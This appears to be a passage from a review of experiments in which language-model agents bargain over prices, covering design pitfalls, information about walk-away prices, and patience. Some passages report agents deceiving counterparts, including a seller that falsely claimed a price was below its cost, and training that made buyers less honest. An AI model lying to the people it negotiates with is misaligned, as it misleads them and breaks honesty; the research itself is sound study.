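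Recording only whether a deal happened, and ignoring the price, doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Manning and colleagues had GPT-4 agents bargain over a mug in 405 runs, which combined nine buyer's budgets, nine seller's minimums and five levels of the seller's sentimental attachment to the mug. Half of the runs ended in a deal. Each extra dollar in the buyer's budget raised the chance of a deal by 3.7 percentage points, and each extra dollar on the seller's minimum lowered it by 3.5. But the budget covered the minimum in 45 of the 81 combinations, and agents that traded in exactly those cases, at any acceptable price, would have produced effects of about 4 points in each direction. The experiment therefore shows that the agents treated their budgets and minimums as limits, which even a pair with a fixed price would mostly do.

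Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, account for failed deals by splitting an agent's expected gain into the chance of a deal and the average gain when there is one. They score cases with no acceptable price separately. An experimenter can use the same split here by reporting the failure rate for every version of the sale next to its average price, and distrusting a slope of price against limit when failures rise with the limit.

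### What else changes with the number

Some prompts contain numbers besides the walk-away prices that can affect the price agreed. The bargaining game in *EpiAgent* (2026) gives each side a target price as well as a walk-away price, and shows both sides an initial price. Suppose that the seller's target is $90, the buyer's is $50, and the agents meet halfway at $70. If the experimenter raises the seller's walk-away price from $40 to $60 but leaves the target alone, the agents may well settle at $70 again. That would look like a habit of the model, even though the agents were following the targets in their instructions. If the seller's target rises along with the walk-away price, the experimenter can't tell which of them moved the price. The experimenter should leave targets out or vary them independently of the walk-away prices.

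The wording of the instructions poses a similar problem. "I'd like at least $40" and "Do not go below $60 under any circumstances" differ in firmness as well as price. A fixed template where only the number changes removes the difference in firmness.

Even then, the number may change what the model assumes about the item. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and varied the prices of 40 groceries from zero to twice the normal level. When they asked the model to fill in details the prompt had left open, it assumed that a product with a higher price also had a more expensive competitor and had cost more on the shopper's last visit. The experiment was meant to vary only the product's price, but it also changed these assumptions. Similarly, an agent might take a $60 minimum as a sign of a better bicycle than a $40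 one, and ask for more for that reason rather than because the seller's position had improved.

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the design of the experiment. Both prompts could fully describe the bicycle's condition and state that the limits were drawn at random and are unrelated to its quality. However, knowing the range of the draw can itself weaken the response, as it does in the Chatterjee–Samuelson game. The experimenter should therefore give the same information in every version and check whether the slopes differ without it.

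Models also react to changes that should not matter. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, switched the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% is not evidence of bias on its own. *Compared to What?* proposes measuring every effect against a placebo, either a paraphrase that alters about as many words as the real change or an irrelevant sentence added to the prompt. It also suggests rerunning the unchanged prompt to see how much the answers vary by chance.

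In the bicycle sale, the experiment changes one number, the seller's minimum price, so a good placebo would change another number that shouldn't affect the deal. The seller's prompt could give her house number as 40 in some runs and 60 in others. If the higher house number also raised the price, the agents would be responding to an irrelevant number, and part of their apparent response to the minimum could have the same cause. Slopes are less exposed to this problem than counts of changed answers because they have a direction. Random sensitivity to wording should raise prices about as often as it lowers them, whereas a higher minimum should raise them. A particular wording can still bias every price in the experiment, so the whole grid is worth repeating in several paraphrases.

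### Roles, items and counterparts

Swapping the two copies changes nothing when both sides use the same model, but the experimenter can swap everything that comes with a role. In the game of Bergemann and colleagues, the seller posts the initial price, which may raise prices throughout the negotiation. Letting the buyer make the first offer in half of the runs would show how much the result depends on who goes first. If the principals' prompts differ in style or detail, each version should appear equally often on the buyer's and the seller's side.

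An experimenter can test whether a default comes from the model's knowledge of prices by disguising the item, for example by replacing a second-hand bicycle with an invented machine part that has no familiar price. If the slopes rise towards one half for the machine part, the model was probably relying on what it knows about bicycle prices. If they stay low, the default may come from a tendency to choose round numbers or from something else in the prompt. The disguised prompt must also leave out anything that reveals the familiar price, such as a list of past sales.

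Each agent's information about the other also has to stay the same while the limits change, including whether it knows the other side's limit and whether its prompt describes the counterpart as a person, an AI or a copy of itself. If both agents can see both limits, changing the seller's minimum also changes the buyer's prompt. Running the grid once with private limits and once with shared ones helps show where a weak response comes from. If the slopes are low with private limits and rise when both agents know them, the agents could use the information but failed to convey it by bargaining. If a higher minimum raises the seller's first ask but not the final price, its effect was lost during the bargaining.

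Miceli-Barone and colleagues acknowledge that using one model in both roles makes it hard to separate that model's quirks from bargaining in general, and they suggest adding other models or scripted opponents. Zhang and colleagues used a program with a hidden limit and a fixed strategy to choose the other side's prices, and tested all 13 of their agents on the same 1,800 simulated cases. A scripted opponent removes the other model's quirks, so any change in the result comes from the agent under test. But it can't replace self-play, because part of the question is whether the buyer's copy gives way when the seller's copy holds out. Running self-play with a second model is a more direct comparison. If two unrelated models show the same slopes, the cause is more likely to be the setting or something that most models share.

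### Percentages of explained variation

Studies with several inputs sometimes report how much of the variation in their results each input explains. These percentages depend heavily on the range the experimenter chose for each input, and they are not slopes, which measure how much the result changes per unit of input.

Suppose the agents behave identically in three experiments. The price rises by 50 cents for each dollar on the seller's minimum, with random variation that has a standard deviation of $5. The experiments differ only in the two minimums they use, each in half of the runs. With minimums of $48 and $52, the minimum explains about 4% of the variation in price. With $40 and $60 it explains 50%, and with $20 and $80 it explains 90%.

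Comparisons between inputs also depend on how widely the experiment varies each one. Suppose the seller's minimum is $20 or $80, the buyer's maximum is $100 or $120, and a one-dollar increase in either raises the price by 50 cents. The minimum then accounts for 90% of the explained variation and the maximum for 10%, but only because the minimum varies over a wider range, not because the agents care more about the seller. Richard Lewontin made a similar objection to heritability estimates in 1974, as Shen and Feldman (2022) recount in *Diversity and its causes*. He argued that dividing up the variation in a trait describes the particular population sampled, under the conditions it lived in.

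Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90% of the explained variation in how their agents divided the surplus. But all their inputs together explained only 15% of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14% of the total. They varied the patience parameter widely, from 0.4 to 0.9, and a narrower range would have reduced the percentage it explained. They also left out deals in which one side lost money, and did not include the model's maker as an input, although the buyer's average share differed by 30 percentage points between makers. The 90% is correct for their design, but a firm can't use it to predict how far the deal would move if the parameter changed from 0.9 to 0.8.

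The same caution applies when people supply the input. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), participants wrote the instructions for their own agents, and according to notes from a talk on the study, differences between individuals accounted for 73% of the variation in outcomes. With the same model, that figure would have been lower if the participants had been more alike.

### An adequate test

For the bicycle sale, a test that deals with these problems could be quite small:

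1. Find the model's usual price with very wide limits. If it is about $75, use minimums of $40, $50 and $60 and maximums of $100, $110 and $120, and add a few versions with a minimum above $75.
2. Run each of the nine main combinations at least 50 times. If prices within a combination have a standard deviation of $8, the margin on each slope is about 0.09.
3. Do this once with private limits and once with both limits known to both agents. Give no target prices, and keep all other information the same.
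4. Let each side open half of the runs, and spread the runs evenly over several paraphrases.
5. Repeat the grid with an invented item, with a second model in self-play, and with an irrelevant number changing in place of the limits. Run the original model against a fixed script as well.
6. Report the average price and failure rate for every combination, both slopes with their confidence intervals, and the sum of the slopes. Give surplus shares in addition to prices.

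The experimenter should also write down beforehand which results would count as a habit. The clearest sign would be slopes that sum to well below 1 when both agents know both limits, few deals fail, and the model's usual price is acceptable throughout.

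## Do agreed prices follow the walk-away prices, and does it matter who knows them?

When one model plays both sides, the agreed price generally follows the walk-away prices. Which side's walk-away price it follows, and how closely, depends on who knows those prices and who makes the last offer. None of the studies below reports fitted slopes for both walk-away prices, so most of the slopes here are calculated from the published surplus shares and scores.

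### An early test with Gemini

The 2024 study by Deng and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which is now several generations old. The prompts mentioned only "an item", so the agents had no familiar price to rely on.

In the first experiment, each agent knew only its own limit. The seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum each took ten values from $1,000 to $1,900, and the agents held ten conversations for each of the 100 combinations. They made a deal in about 92% of conversations where one was worth making and in about 5% of the others. The average deviation from the midpoint between the two limits was 8.7% of the surplus. If that figure counts distance in either direction, it rules out a fixed price, because a pair that always settled on $1,450, or the nearest acceptable price, would average 32%. If deviations above and below the midpoint cancelled out, it rules out very little. The paper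 plots the average prices as a heat map without numbers, so we can't calculate how much the price changed with each limit.

Outcomes varied widely between conversations. In the five sample dialogues, the seller's minimum was $1,000 and the buyer's maximum was $1,100. Three dialogues ended in deals, at $1,000, $1,100 and $1,200, the last of which exceeded the buyer's limit. The other two ended without a deal.

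In the second experiment, both agents knew both limits. The seller's minimum stayed at $1,000 while the buyer's maximum ran from $1,000 to $2,900, although the paper's introduction describes the reverse, with a fixed buyer's value and a varying seller's cost. Once the maximum reached about $2,000, the seller's share of the surplus stayed roughly constant. With a constant share *k*, the price still rises by *k* dollars for every dollar added to the buyer's maximum.

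| Version | Seller's share | Price at a maximum of $2,000 | Price at a maximum of $2,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both impatient, both know both limits | 0.78 | $1,780 | $2,482 |
| Both patient, both know both limits | 0.63 | $1,630 | $2,197 |
| Both impatient, only the buyer knows both | 0.50 | $1,500 | $1,950 |

The slopes on the buyer's maximum are thus about 0.78, 0.63 and 0.50. The seller's minimum never changed, so its slope can't be estimated from this experiment. If the share stayed at 0.78 for other minimums, the slope in the first version would be 0.22. But a rule that ignored the minimum and always started from $1,000 would fit the same data.

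Deng and colleagues set the agents' patience through the wording of their prompts. The impatient seller was "a busy agent" who wanted to close quickly "even if that means settling for a slightly lower price". They then used Rubinstein's formula to infer a patience parameter from each split, and got 0.28 for the impatient pair and 0.59 for the patient one. The direction of the difference fits the theory, in which moving first is worth more when both sides are impatient, and the seller always moved first. But only the patient agents were also told to keep negotiating after an acceptable offer and to treat the other side's limit as a target price, and either instruction could have changed the split by itself.

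### When both agents know both limits

More recently, *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Separate copies of each model bargained over one item. The researchers drew 15 pairs of walk-away prices from the range $20 to $100, five each with a small, medium and large surplus. The models played each pair twice, once with the seller starting and once with the buyer. The talks lasted two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject.

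When a negotiation is limited to two messages, the side that starts makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. GPT-5.1 sellers who knew the buyer's maximum took 97.3% of the surplus when they started and 0.4% when the buyer did. No valid deal can give a side more than 100% of the surplus, so nearly every price must have been close to the buyer's maximum when the seller started and close to the seller's minimum when the buyer did. We could infer less about individual prices from an average near 50%. The price therefore followed almost entirely the walk-away price of the side that received the offer.

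The next table gives the slopes these shares imply if each share was the same in every market. This assumption is safe for shares near 0% or 100%, but only a guess for those in between.

| Model and length of talks | Who starts | Seller's share | Slope on seller's minimum | Slope on buyer's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two messages | Seller | 97.3% | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.1, two messages | Buyer | 0.4% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
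| GPT-5.1, six messages | Seller | 74.5% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.1, six messages | Buyer | 32.6% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Seller | 98.7% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Grok 4.7, six messages | Buyer | 17.4% | 0.83 | 0.17 |

In theory, the player who starts should still take everything in longer talks, because waiting carries no penalty in this game and the same player also makes the final offer. Grok 4.7 comes close to doing so, but most of the other models moved towards an equal split as the talks grew longer.

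That equal split is also evidence that prices followed the limits. Erdogan and colleagues score each deal as 4*k*(1 − *k*), which is 1 for an equal split and 0 when one side takes everything, and they count a failed negotiation as 0. With six messages and both limits known, GPT-6 Sol scored 0.83. A pair that always settled on $60, the middle of the range, or on the nearest acceptable price when $60 wasn't acceptable, would score about 0.4 on average in markets drawn this way. With only 15 pairs of limits, that figure could easily be 0.1 higher or lower, but a fixed price still can't explain GPT-6 Sol's result. A low score is harder to interpret, because it can come from a fixed price or from a starter who takes everything.

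The same study includes double auctions, in which three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time and the auction pairs high bids with low asks. Revealing everyone's exact values and costs, instead of only their rankings, reduced the total gains for nine of the ten models. For Claude Opus 5.5, they fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so profitable trades failed. This suggests that publishing limits can reduce gains in a market where nobody can revise a price, but it doesn't measure how a negotiated price follows one principal's limit.

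### When each agent knows only its own limit

Erdogan and colleagues also ran the bargaining game with private limits, telling the agents only that a mutually profitable price existed. With six messages, GPT-5.1 scored 0.77, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 each scored 0.71. These scores are also well above the 0.4 that a fixed price would score, so the agreed prices must have depended substantially on each side's private limit.

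Revealing the exact limits raised the scores of seven models and lowered those of three. Grok 4.7 changed the most. Its agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but the average score of its completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Its copies had split deals fairly evenly when the limits were private, but once the starting copy could see the other side's limit, it pushed the price to that limit. A principal represented by the responding copy would have been better off keeping her limit private, even at the risk of losing the sale.

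The results are less clear-cut in *AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, 2026), a benchmark of 111 buying and selling tasks. One model plays every role by default, so the main results are self-play. A separate experiment pairs different models. Each side's walk-away price is private, and the prompts forbid the agents to reveal it. Thirteen of the tasks have a single buyer, seller and product.

*AgenticPay* reports scores instead of prices. Each side's score is a fixed bonus for making a deal, plus a bonus proportional to its share of the surplus, minus a small penalty for each extra round, so we can calculate the average shares. In the 13 simple tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 sellers got about 64% of the surplus and GPT-5.2 sellers about 70%. A third score, which rewards even splits, implies that these shares had a standard deviation between tasks of roughly 24 percentage points for both models.

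So neither model applied a constant split to the limits it received. Something else about each task affected the price. It may have been the asking price in the seller's prompt, or it may have been the product information, since the tasks range from a used phone to the sale of a business. Each task ran only once per model, and the paper doesn't list prices by walk-away value, so we can't estimate how much the agreed price changes with the walk-away price or tell these explanations apart.

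### When only one agent knows both limits

Miceli-Barone and colleagues more systematically varied which agents knew the other side's walk-away price. In their grocery negotiations, the two agents make simultaneous offers, as in the Chatterjee–Samuelson game, but repeat them for up to six rounds, until the buyer's bid meets the seller's ask. An agent that doesn't know the other's walk-away price still knows the range it was drawn from. Each of the five models played both sides in 80 negotiations per condition, and at least 97.5% ended in a deal. The table shows the seller's average share in completed deals.

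| Model | Both know both limits | Only the seller knows both | Only the buyer knows both | Each knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Knowing both sides' walk-away prices made an agent do worse. Sellers who knew both got less than half of the surplus, while sellers who knew only their own got about two thirds when the buyer knew both. Standard theories of bargaining with one informed side predict the opposite.

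One trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows how this happens. The seller would take no less than $3.03 for a six-pack of water, and the buyer would pay up to $4.88. The buyer knew both numbers, yet opened at $3.50, 47 cents above the seller's minimum. The seller knew only that the buyer's maximum was between $3.88 and $5.00, and opened at $4.75. They settled on $4.10, which gave the seller 58% of the surplus.

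The opening offers follow this pattern across the experiment. Agents who didn't know the other side's limit typically opened about a fifth of the way into the range where that limit could fall, measured from the end that favored them. About two thirds of these offers were beyond what the other side could accept, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew both limits. The uninformed agents later conceded more, but their opening offers were so extreme that they still finished ahead. The informed agents opened slightly more modestly than they did under full information and also conceded more.

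Other experiments found that knowing the other side's limit helps. In the two-message games of Erdogan and colleagues, sellers who made the only offer gained from knowing the buyer's maximum in all ten models. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, sellers got 78% of the surplus when they knew the buyer's maximum and 50% when they didn't. Only the seller's knowledge changed between the two versions, because the buyer knew both limits in each, although Deng and colleagues describe the difference as the buyer's information advantage.

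The rules of the talks probably explain much of the disagreement. An agent that makes the only offer can base its price directly on the other side's limit. Over several rounds of simultaneous offers, it can concede that advantage. The uninformed agents in the grocery study also knew a narrow range and could start ambitiously from its far end, while Deng and colleagues' uninformed seller had no range. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not vary the width of the range, and they note that the effect was absent in the smaller Qwen3-8B.

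### How a private limit reaches the price

If the seller's minimum for her bicycle rises from $40 to $60, the increase could affect the deal at several points, starting with the opening offers. When both agents in the grocery study knew both limits, each opened on average 88% of the way from its own limit to the other's. If the bicycle agents always did the same, the seller's opening ask would rise only from $92.80 to $95.20, while the buyer's opening bid would rise from $47.20 to $64.80. The midpoint would rise by the expected $10, mostly because of the buyer's higher bid.

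A buyer who can't see the seller's minimum can't make that adjustment. The seller's agent has to convey any change in the minimum, and its opening offer may convey little of it. In a sale of a loaf of bread, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller explained in its private notes that it opened at $3.20 to be near the top of the buyer's possible range. It didn't give its own minimum, $1.32, as a reason. If agents choose their openings this way, a higher minimum can affect the price only later, through smaller or slower concessions.

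Deng and colleagues prompted their agents to restate their walk-away price and compare it with the latest offer before every message. An agent whose prompt mentions that price once, among many other details, may not use it as consistently, but none of these studies tested this.

Agents can also tell each other their limits. The bread seller told the buyer that it couldn't go below $2.30, and the loaf sold for exactly that. The buyer would have paid up to $2.64, and an equal split would have been $1.98. One sale can't show whether the seller would have made the same claim with a minimum of $1.60. If so, the price would have followed the claim instead of the instruction.

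One of Erdogan and colleagues' transcripts shows that a false claim can mislead the other side. The two agents were different models, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer with a value of $26.60. The seller said $25 was below its cost, although it had already calculated in its private reasoning that $25 would bring a $2.60 profit. The buyer concluded the cost was probably above $25 and raised its bid to $26. The seller refused that too, so the talks failed.

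However, information about the limits travels mainly through the offers, not the messages. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues let GPT-5.2 agents exchange only offers, the advantage of an uninformed buyer fell by about half, while that of an uninformed seller barely changed. When Liang and Xu removed the text from their supply-contract negotiations, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. Messages can therefore still change who gains.

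A walk-away price can affect whether a model refuses an offer, even if it has had no effect until then. Refusal isn't perfectly reliable, though. In 180 bargaining games with private walk-away prices, Claude Sonnet 5 tried 13 times to accept an offer that would have lost its principal money. In 11 of those cases, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. The experiment's software blocked the trades. In 90 games where both walk-away prices were known, it made no such attempts.

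### When an agent reveals its limit

Suppose the bicycle seller's agent announces that her minimum is $40, and the buyer's agent offers $40 and refuses to go higher. The bicycle sells for $40. If her minimum rises to $60 and her agent announces that, the bicycle sells for $60. The price rises dollar for dollar with her minimum, a slope of 1, but she gains nothing from either sale because her agent told the buyer's agent the lowest price she would accept.

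Liu's scripted opponent follows this strategy and also exploits weaker hints. If the agent reveals a deadline, a lack of alternatives or even eagerness, the script concedes at most half of the surplus. Liu describes the script as deliberately harsher than current language models.

Actual copies of a model often bargain less aggressively. In a banana sale between two copies of GPT-5.2, the seller truthfully said that $1.20 was its minimum. The buyer had just bid $1.40 and could have held or lowered that bid, but it raised it to $1.55. They settled at that price, which gave the seller 44% of the surplus. This fits the broader results, in which knowing the other side's limit did not get an agent a better price.

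Dishonesty didn't help the informed agents either. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate each informed agent's honesty from 0 to 4, and in the conditions where only one side knew both limits, all five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to "misleading but technically true". The uninformed agents mostly trusted the claims a fair amount, yet still did better than the informed ones. The exact ratings may be unreliable, since GPT-5.2 matched a human rater on only 27% of the scores in a check of 20 negotiations. We also can't learn whether lying helps by comparing the models, because when nearly every negotiation ends in a deal, two copies of one model must each get about half the surplus, averaged over both roles, however honest the model is.

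Training can make a model bargain harder against an untrained copy of itself. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B buyers to maximise their own surplus against an untrained copy of the same model. When only the buyer knew both walk-away prices, training lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and the buyer's honesty rating fell by about 0.35 points. With one of the two training methods, the buyer's advantage almost vanished when the researchers removed the messages, so it depended on what the buyer said. A seller whose agent reveals her walk-away price may therefore lose little to today's untrained copy but much more once the buyer's model has been trained further.

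## Do deals respond to deadlines, impatience and outside options?

A principal who can wait, or who has other offers, expects a better deal than one who is desperate. Two self-play studies had different results on whether her agent gets it. In Shah and colleagues' house-sale negotiations, verbal descriptions of urgency and alternatives rarely moved the price in the expected direction. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, both agents saw each side's patience as a number, and the split changed with patience, though by much less than theory predicts.

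### Six versions of a house sale

Shah and colleagues tested four small OpenAI models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini. Each model played both sides of the same house sale 100 times, with limits of $225,000 and $235,000. The median price was $225,000 for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. People who negotiated over the same house in an earlier experiment reached a median of $230,000, the midpoint of the two limits.

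The researchers then rewrote the prompts to make one or both sides strong or weak. A strong side had good alternatives and no hurry, while a weak side had poor alternatives and an urgent need to close. Alternatives and urgency always changed together, so the results can't separate their effects. Each scenario had two versions, with and without a description of the house and a list of nearby sales. The table gives the median prices in thousands of dollars.

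| Model | House details given? | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer | Both weak | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Yes | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230 | 233.8 | 233.8 | 230 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | No | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Yes | 235 | 235 | 235 | 235 | 235 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | No | 232.5 | 232.5 | 231 | 235 | 231 | 235 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
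| GPT-4o-mini | No | 225 | 225 | 227.5 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 226.3 | 235 | 235 | 233.8 | 225 | 225 |
| o4-mini | No | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |

With the house details, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in five. (In their text, Shah and colleagues count only three and four such scenarios, which doesn't match their own table.)

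To test for leverage, we can compare a strong seller with a weak one, and a strong buyer with a weak one, while the other side stays neutral. That makes 16 comparisons across the four models and two versions of the prompts. The median price didn't change in 11 of them. It moved in favour of the stronger side in two, by about $4,000 each time, and in favour of the weaker side in three. The largest shift toward the weaker side was for o4-mini with the house details, where a strong seller got $226,300 and a weak seller, trying to sell in a recession, got $235,000.

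Shah and colleagues conclude that the models aim for fixed points regardless of leverage or context. The table supports this conclusion better for leverage than for context. Without the house details, GPT-4.1-mini's medians fell from between $230,000 and $233,800 to exactly $225,000 in every scenario, so the description of the house mattered more than either side's bargaining position.

### What the prompts asked for

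GPT-4o-mini's fixed point may have come from the instructions. Shah and colleagues print one prompt for a strong buyer and one for a weak buyer, and both set a target price of $225,000, which is also the seller's secret minimum. If the buyer's agent holds out for its target and the seller's agent refuses only offers below its minimum, they will settle at $225,000 regardless of leverage. That is also the only price in both sides' printed prompts. GPT-4o-mini may have been following the buyer's instructions closely rather than falling back on a habit. The target can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4.1-nano's buyers usually paid close to their maximum.

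The sellers' prompts have a similar problem. The weak seller wants to sell "come what may" but still prefers a price of $240,000. The strong seller asks $240,000 but will keep the house unless an offer meets her minimum of $225,000. Read literally, the weak seller's instructions are more ambitious, which may be why o4-mini got the weak seller a higher price.

Even with better prompts, the price should not necessarily have moved, because the limits were $225,000 and $235,000 in every scenario. A buyer with several other houses available would normally have a lower maximum, and a buyer whose family needs a home at once would have a higher one. If the $235,000 already reflects the buyer's alternatives and urgency, then the strong and weak buyers are in the same position, and an equal split gives $230,000 for both.

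If the $235,000 is only a budget, the alternatives should matter, but how much depends on their prices. The strong buyer's prompt mentions a couple of similar houses "around the same price". A house at $240,000 would be over his budget and so wouldn't help him, while one at $228,000 would be a good reason to refuse any higher price. One at $232,000 would matter if the two sides split the difference starting from the best alternative. It would not matter if an alternative counts only when it beats the deal he could otherwise expect, since he could already expect to pay $230,000 here. Without a price for the other houses, the 11 unchanged medians are weak evidence that the models did anything wrong, but the three changes in favour of the weaker side are harder to justify.

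The human median is also less informative than it seems. Nearby sales on the list work out at $124 to $125 per square foot, which puts this house at about $230,000. People could have reached that price just by valuing the house, without considering their private limits. Shah and colleagues also don't report human results for the six scenarios, so we can't tell whether people would have used their leverage better.

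### Patience as a number

In Liang and Xu's negotiations, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate over a quantity and a total payment, taking turns for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high or low. If the talks fail, both sides get nothing, so neither has an outside option. Each agent's prompt gives both sides' patience parameters and the formula that applies them, so neither agent has to guess how impatient the other is.

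The main experiment had 16 conditions, combining two levels of demand, two choices of which side opens and four pairs of patience parameters. Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated with a copy of itself 15 times in each condition, for 2,160 negotiations in total. In the next table, the first prediction comes from Rubinstein's formula, averaged over which side opens. The second is Liang and Xu's benchmark, which accounts for the buyer's private knowledge of demand.

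| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share in Rubinstein's model | Buyer's share in Liang and Xu's benchmark | Actual buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50.0% | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 23.0% | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 10.9% | 13.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 89.1% | 91.4% | 70.9% |

When the buyer changes from the impatient side (third row) to the patient side (fourth row), his share rises by 31 percentage points, about two fifths of the 78-point rise that both predictions imply. The average price falls from $45.18 to $37.44 a unit. In Kahn and Murnighan's experiment, which used a rather different game, the shift among people was 48% to 88% of the predicted size.

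The response was also uneven. Cutting the buyer's patience parameter from 0.9 to 0.7 should have lowered his share of the surplus by 27 points, but his share changed by only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 4. Cutting it to 0.4 lowered his share by 11 points, while the same cut for the seller lowered the seller's share by 19. A firm therefore can't assume that a small change in patience will have a proportionate effect, or the same effect on both sides.

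Which agent made the first offer barely affected the split. Both prompts state that the proposer gets a larger share, and Rubinstein's formula predicts an advantage of 5 to 9 points in these conditions. Buyers' share was 54.1% when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they didn't.

Patience had about the same effect when more profit was at stake. Liang and Xu repeated the experiment for OpenAI's models with a resale price of $120, which tripled the profit margin. The buyer's share then ranged from 37% when the buyer was the impatient side to 75% when the seller was, a gap of 38 points, compared with 40 points at the original price.

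Of the factors the experiment varied, patience had the strongest effect on the split, but most of the variation in the split had other causes. Among negotiations with the same pair of parameters, the buyer's share had a standard deviation of 30 to 37 points. Some of that variation was chance, and some came from differences between the models.

Agents settled only a little sooner when delay reduced their gains more. Deals took 3.4 rounds on average when both parameters were 0.9 and 2.6 rounds when the buyer's was 0.4. In theory, nearly all of them should have closed in the first or second round. A buyer with a parameter of 0.4 who settles in the third round keeps only 16% of the value of his gain, so under the prompt's formula, the delay could hurt him more than a poor split.

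### Each company's default

The buyer's average share ranged from 40% with OpenAI's models to 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu also ran 540 negotiations with every mention of patience removed from the prompts, and the buyers' shares were close to those averages. This suggests that the averages are a fair measure of the default split for each company's models in this game.

| Company | Average over all four patience pairs | No patience in the prompt | Both at 0.9 | Buyer at 0.4, seller at 0.9 |
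|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 40% | 40% | 32% | 23% |
| Google | 50% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 70% | 73% | 70% | 68% |

When the buyer became impatient, his share of the surplus fell by more than 22 points with Google's models, over half of the 39 points that Rubinstein's formula predicts. It fell by 9 points with OpenAI's models and by only 2 with Alibaba's. The OpenAI figure is less reliable, because 54% of GPT-4o-mini's deals with both parameters at 0.9 lost money for one side, and a share of the surplus means little in such a deal. OpenAI's models reacted more strongly when the seller was impatient, and the buyer's share was then 63%.

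Alibaba's Qwen models also barely responded to another advantage for the seller. In an experiment with an impatient buyer, Liang and Xu raised the seller's initial estimate of the chance of high demand from 30% to 70%. A seller who expects high demand should ask for more. The buyer's share fell by 12 points with Google's models and by 8 with OpenAI's, but by less than 2 with Qwen. Someone who sells through a Qwen agent to a buyer with the same agent would gain almost nothing from the buyer's impatience, even though the seller's prompt states exactly how impatient the buyer is.

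The agents' private reasoning suggests why. When Liang and Xu paired the strongest models of different companies, Gemini-3-Pro reasoned explicitly about who was more patient. Qwen3-Max wrote little reasoning and, as a seller, tended to add a modest margin to its costs. The pair of bicycle agents did something similar when they always agreed on $10 more than the seller's minimum. A price set this way depends only on the seller's costs, so the buyer keeps most of the surplus however impatient he is. In self-play, Qwen3-Max buyers got 91% of the surplus.

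The pairings between companies don't suggest that self-play weakens the response to impatience, as it might if both copies lean towards the same settlement. In the cross-company pairings, the buyer's share rose from 46% when the buyer was the impatient side to 81% when the seller was, a difference of 34 or 35 points. That is only slightly more than the 31 points in self-play, even though the cross-company pairings used only the strongest models.

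### The principal's real patience

A parameter of 0.9 in an agent's prompt implies that each round of talks costs the firm a tenth of its gain. A round between agents takes seconds, so the loss is rarely that large. The firm's real cost of delay depends on things like how long its managers take to approve a contract. Liang and Xu call this cost the firm's economic patience, and the parameter in the prompt its strategic patience.

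To find out which patience value a firm should put in its prompt, the researchers set one side's prompted patience to 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4 and kept the other side's at 0.9. They then calculated what each deal was worth to a firm whose real patience was 0.9 or 0.7. The table shows how many of the nine models did best, on average, with each approach.

| Principal | Real patience | Best to state it truthfully | Best to state less | Best to state more |
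|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 0.9 | 4 | 5 | Not tested |
| Seller | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | Not tested |
| Buyer | 0.7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Seller | 0.7 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The sellers' results mostly fit the theory that a reputation for patience earns a larger share of the surplus. But five models got better results for a patient buyer when the prompt made him look less patient than he was, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. GPT-5-mini gained its buyer an extra $234 per negotiation this way, and the average surplus available was about $1,560.

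The earlier figures partly explain this. Lowering the buyer's parameter to 0.7 made the agents hurry but had almost no effect on his average share. The talks lasted 3.1 rounds instead of 3.4, and fewer of them failed. If the agents had followed Rubinstein's formula, the buyer would have lost more than half of his share.

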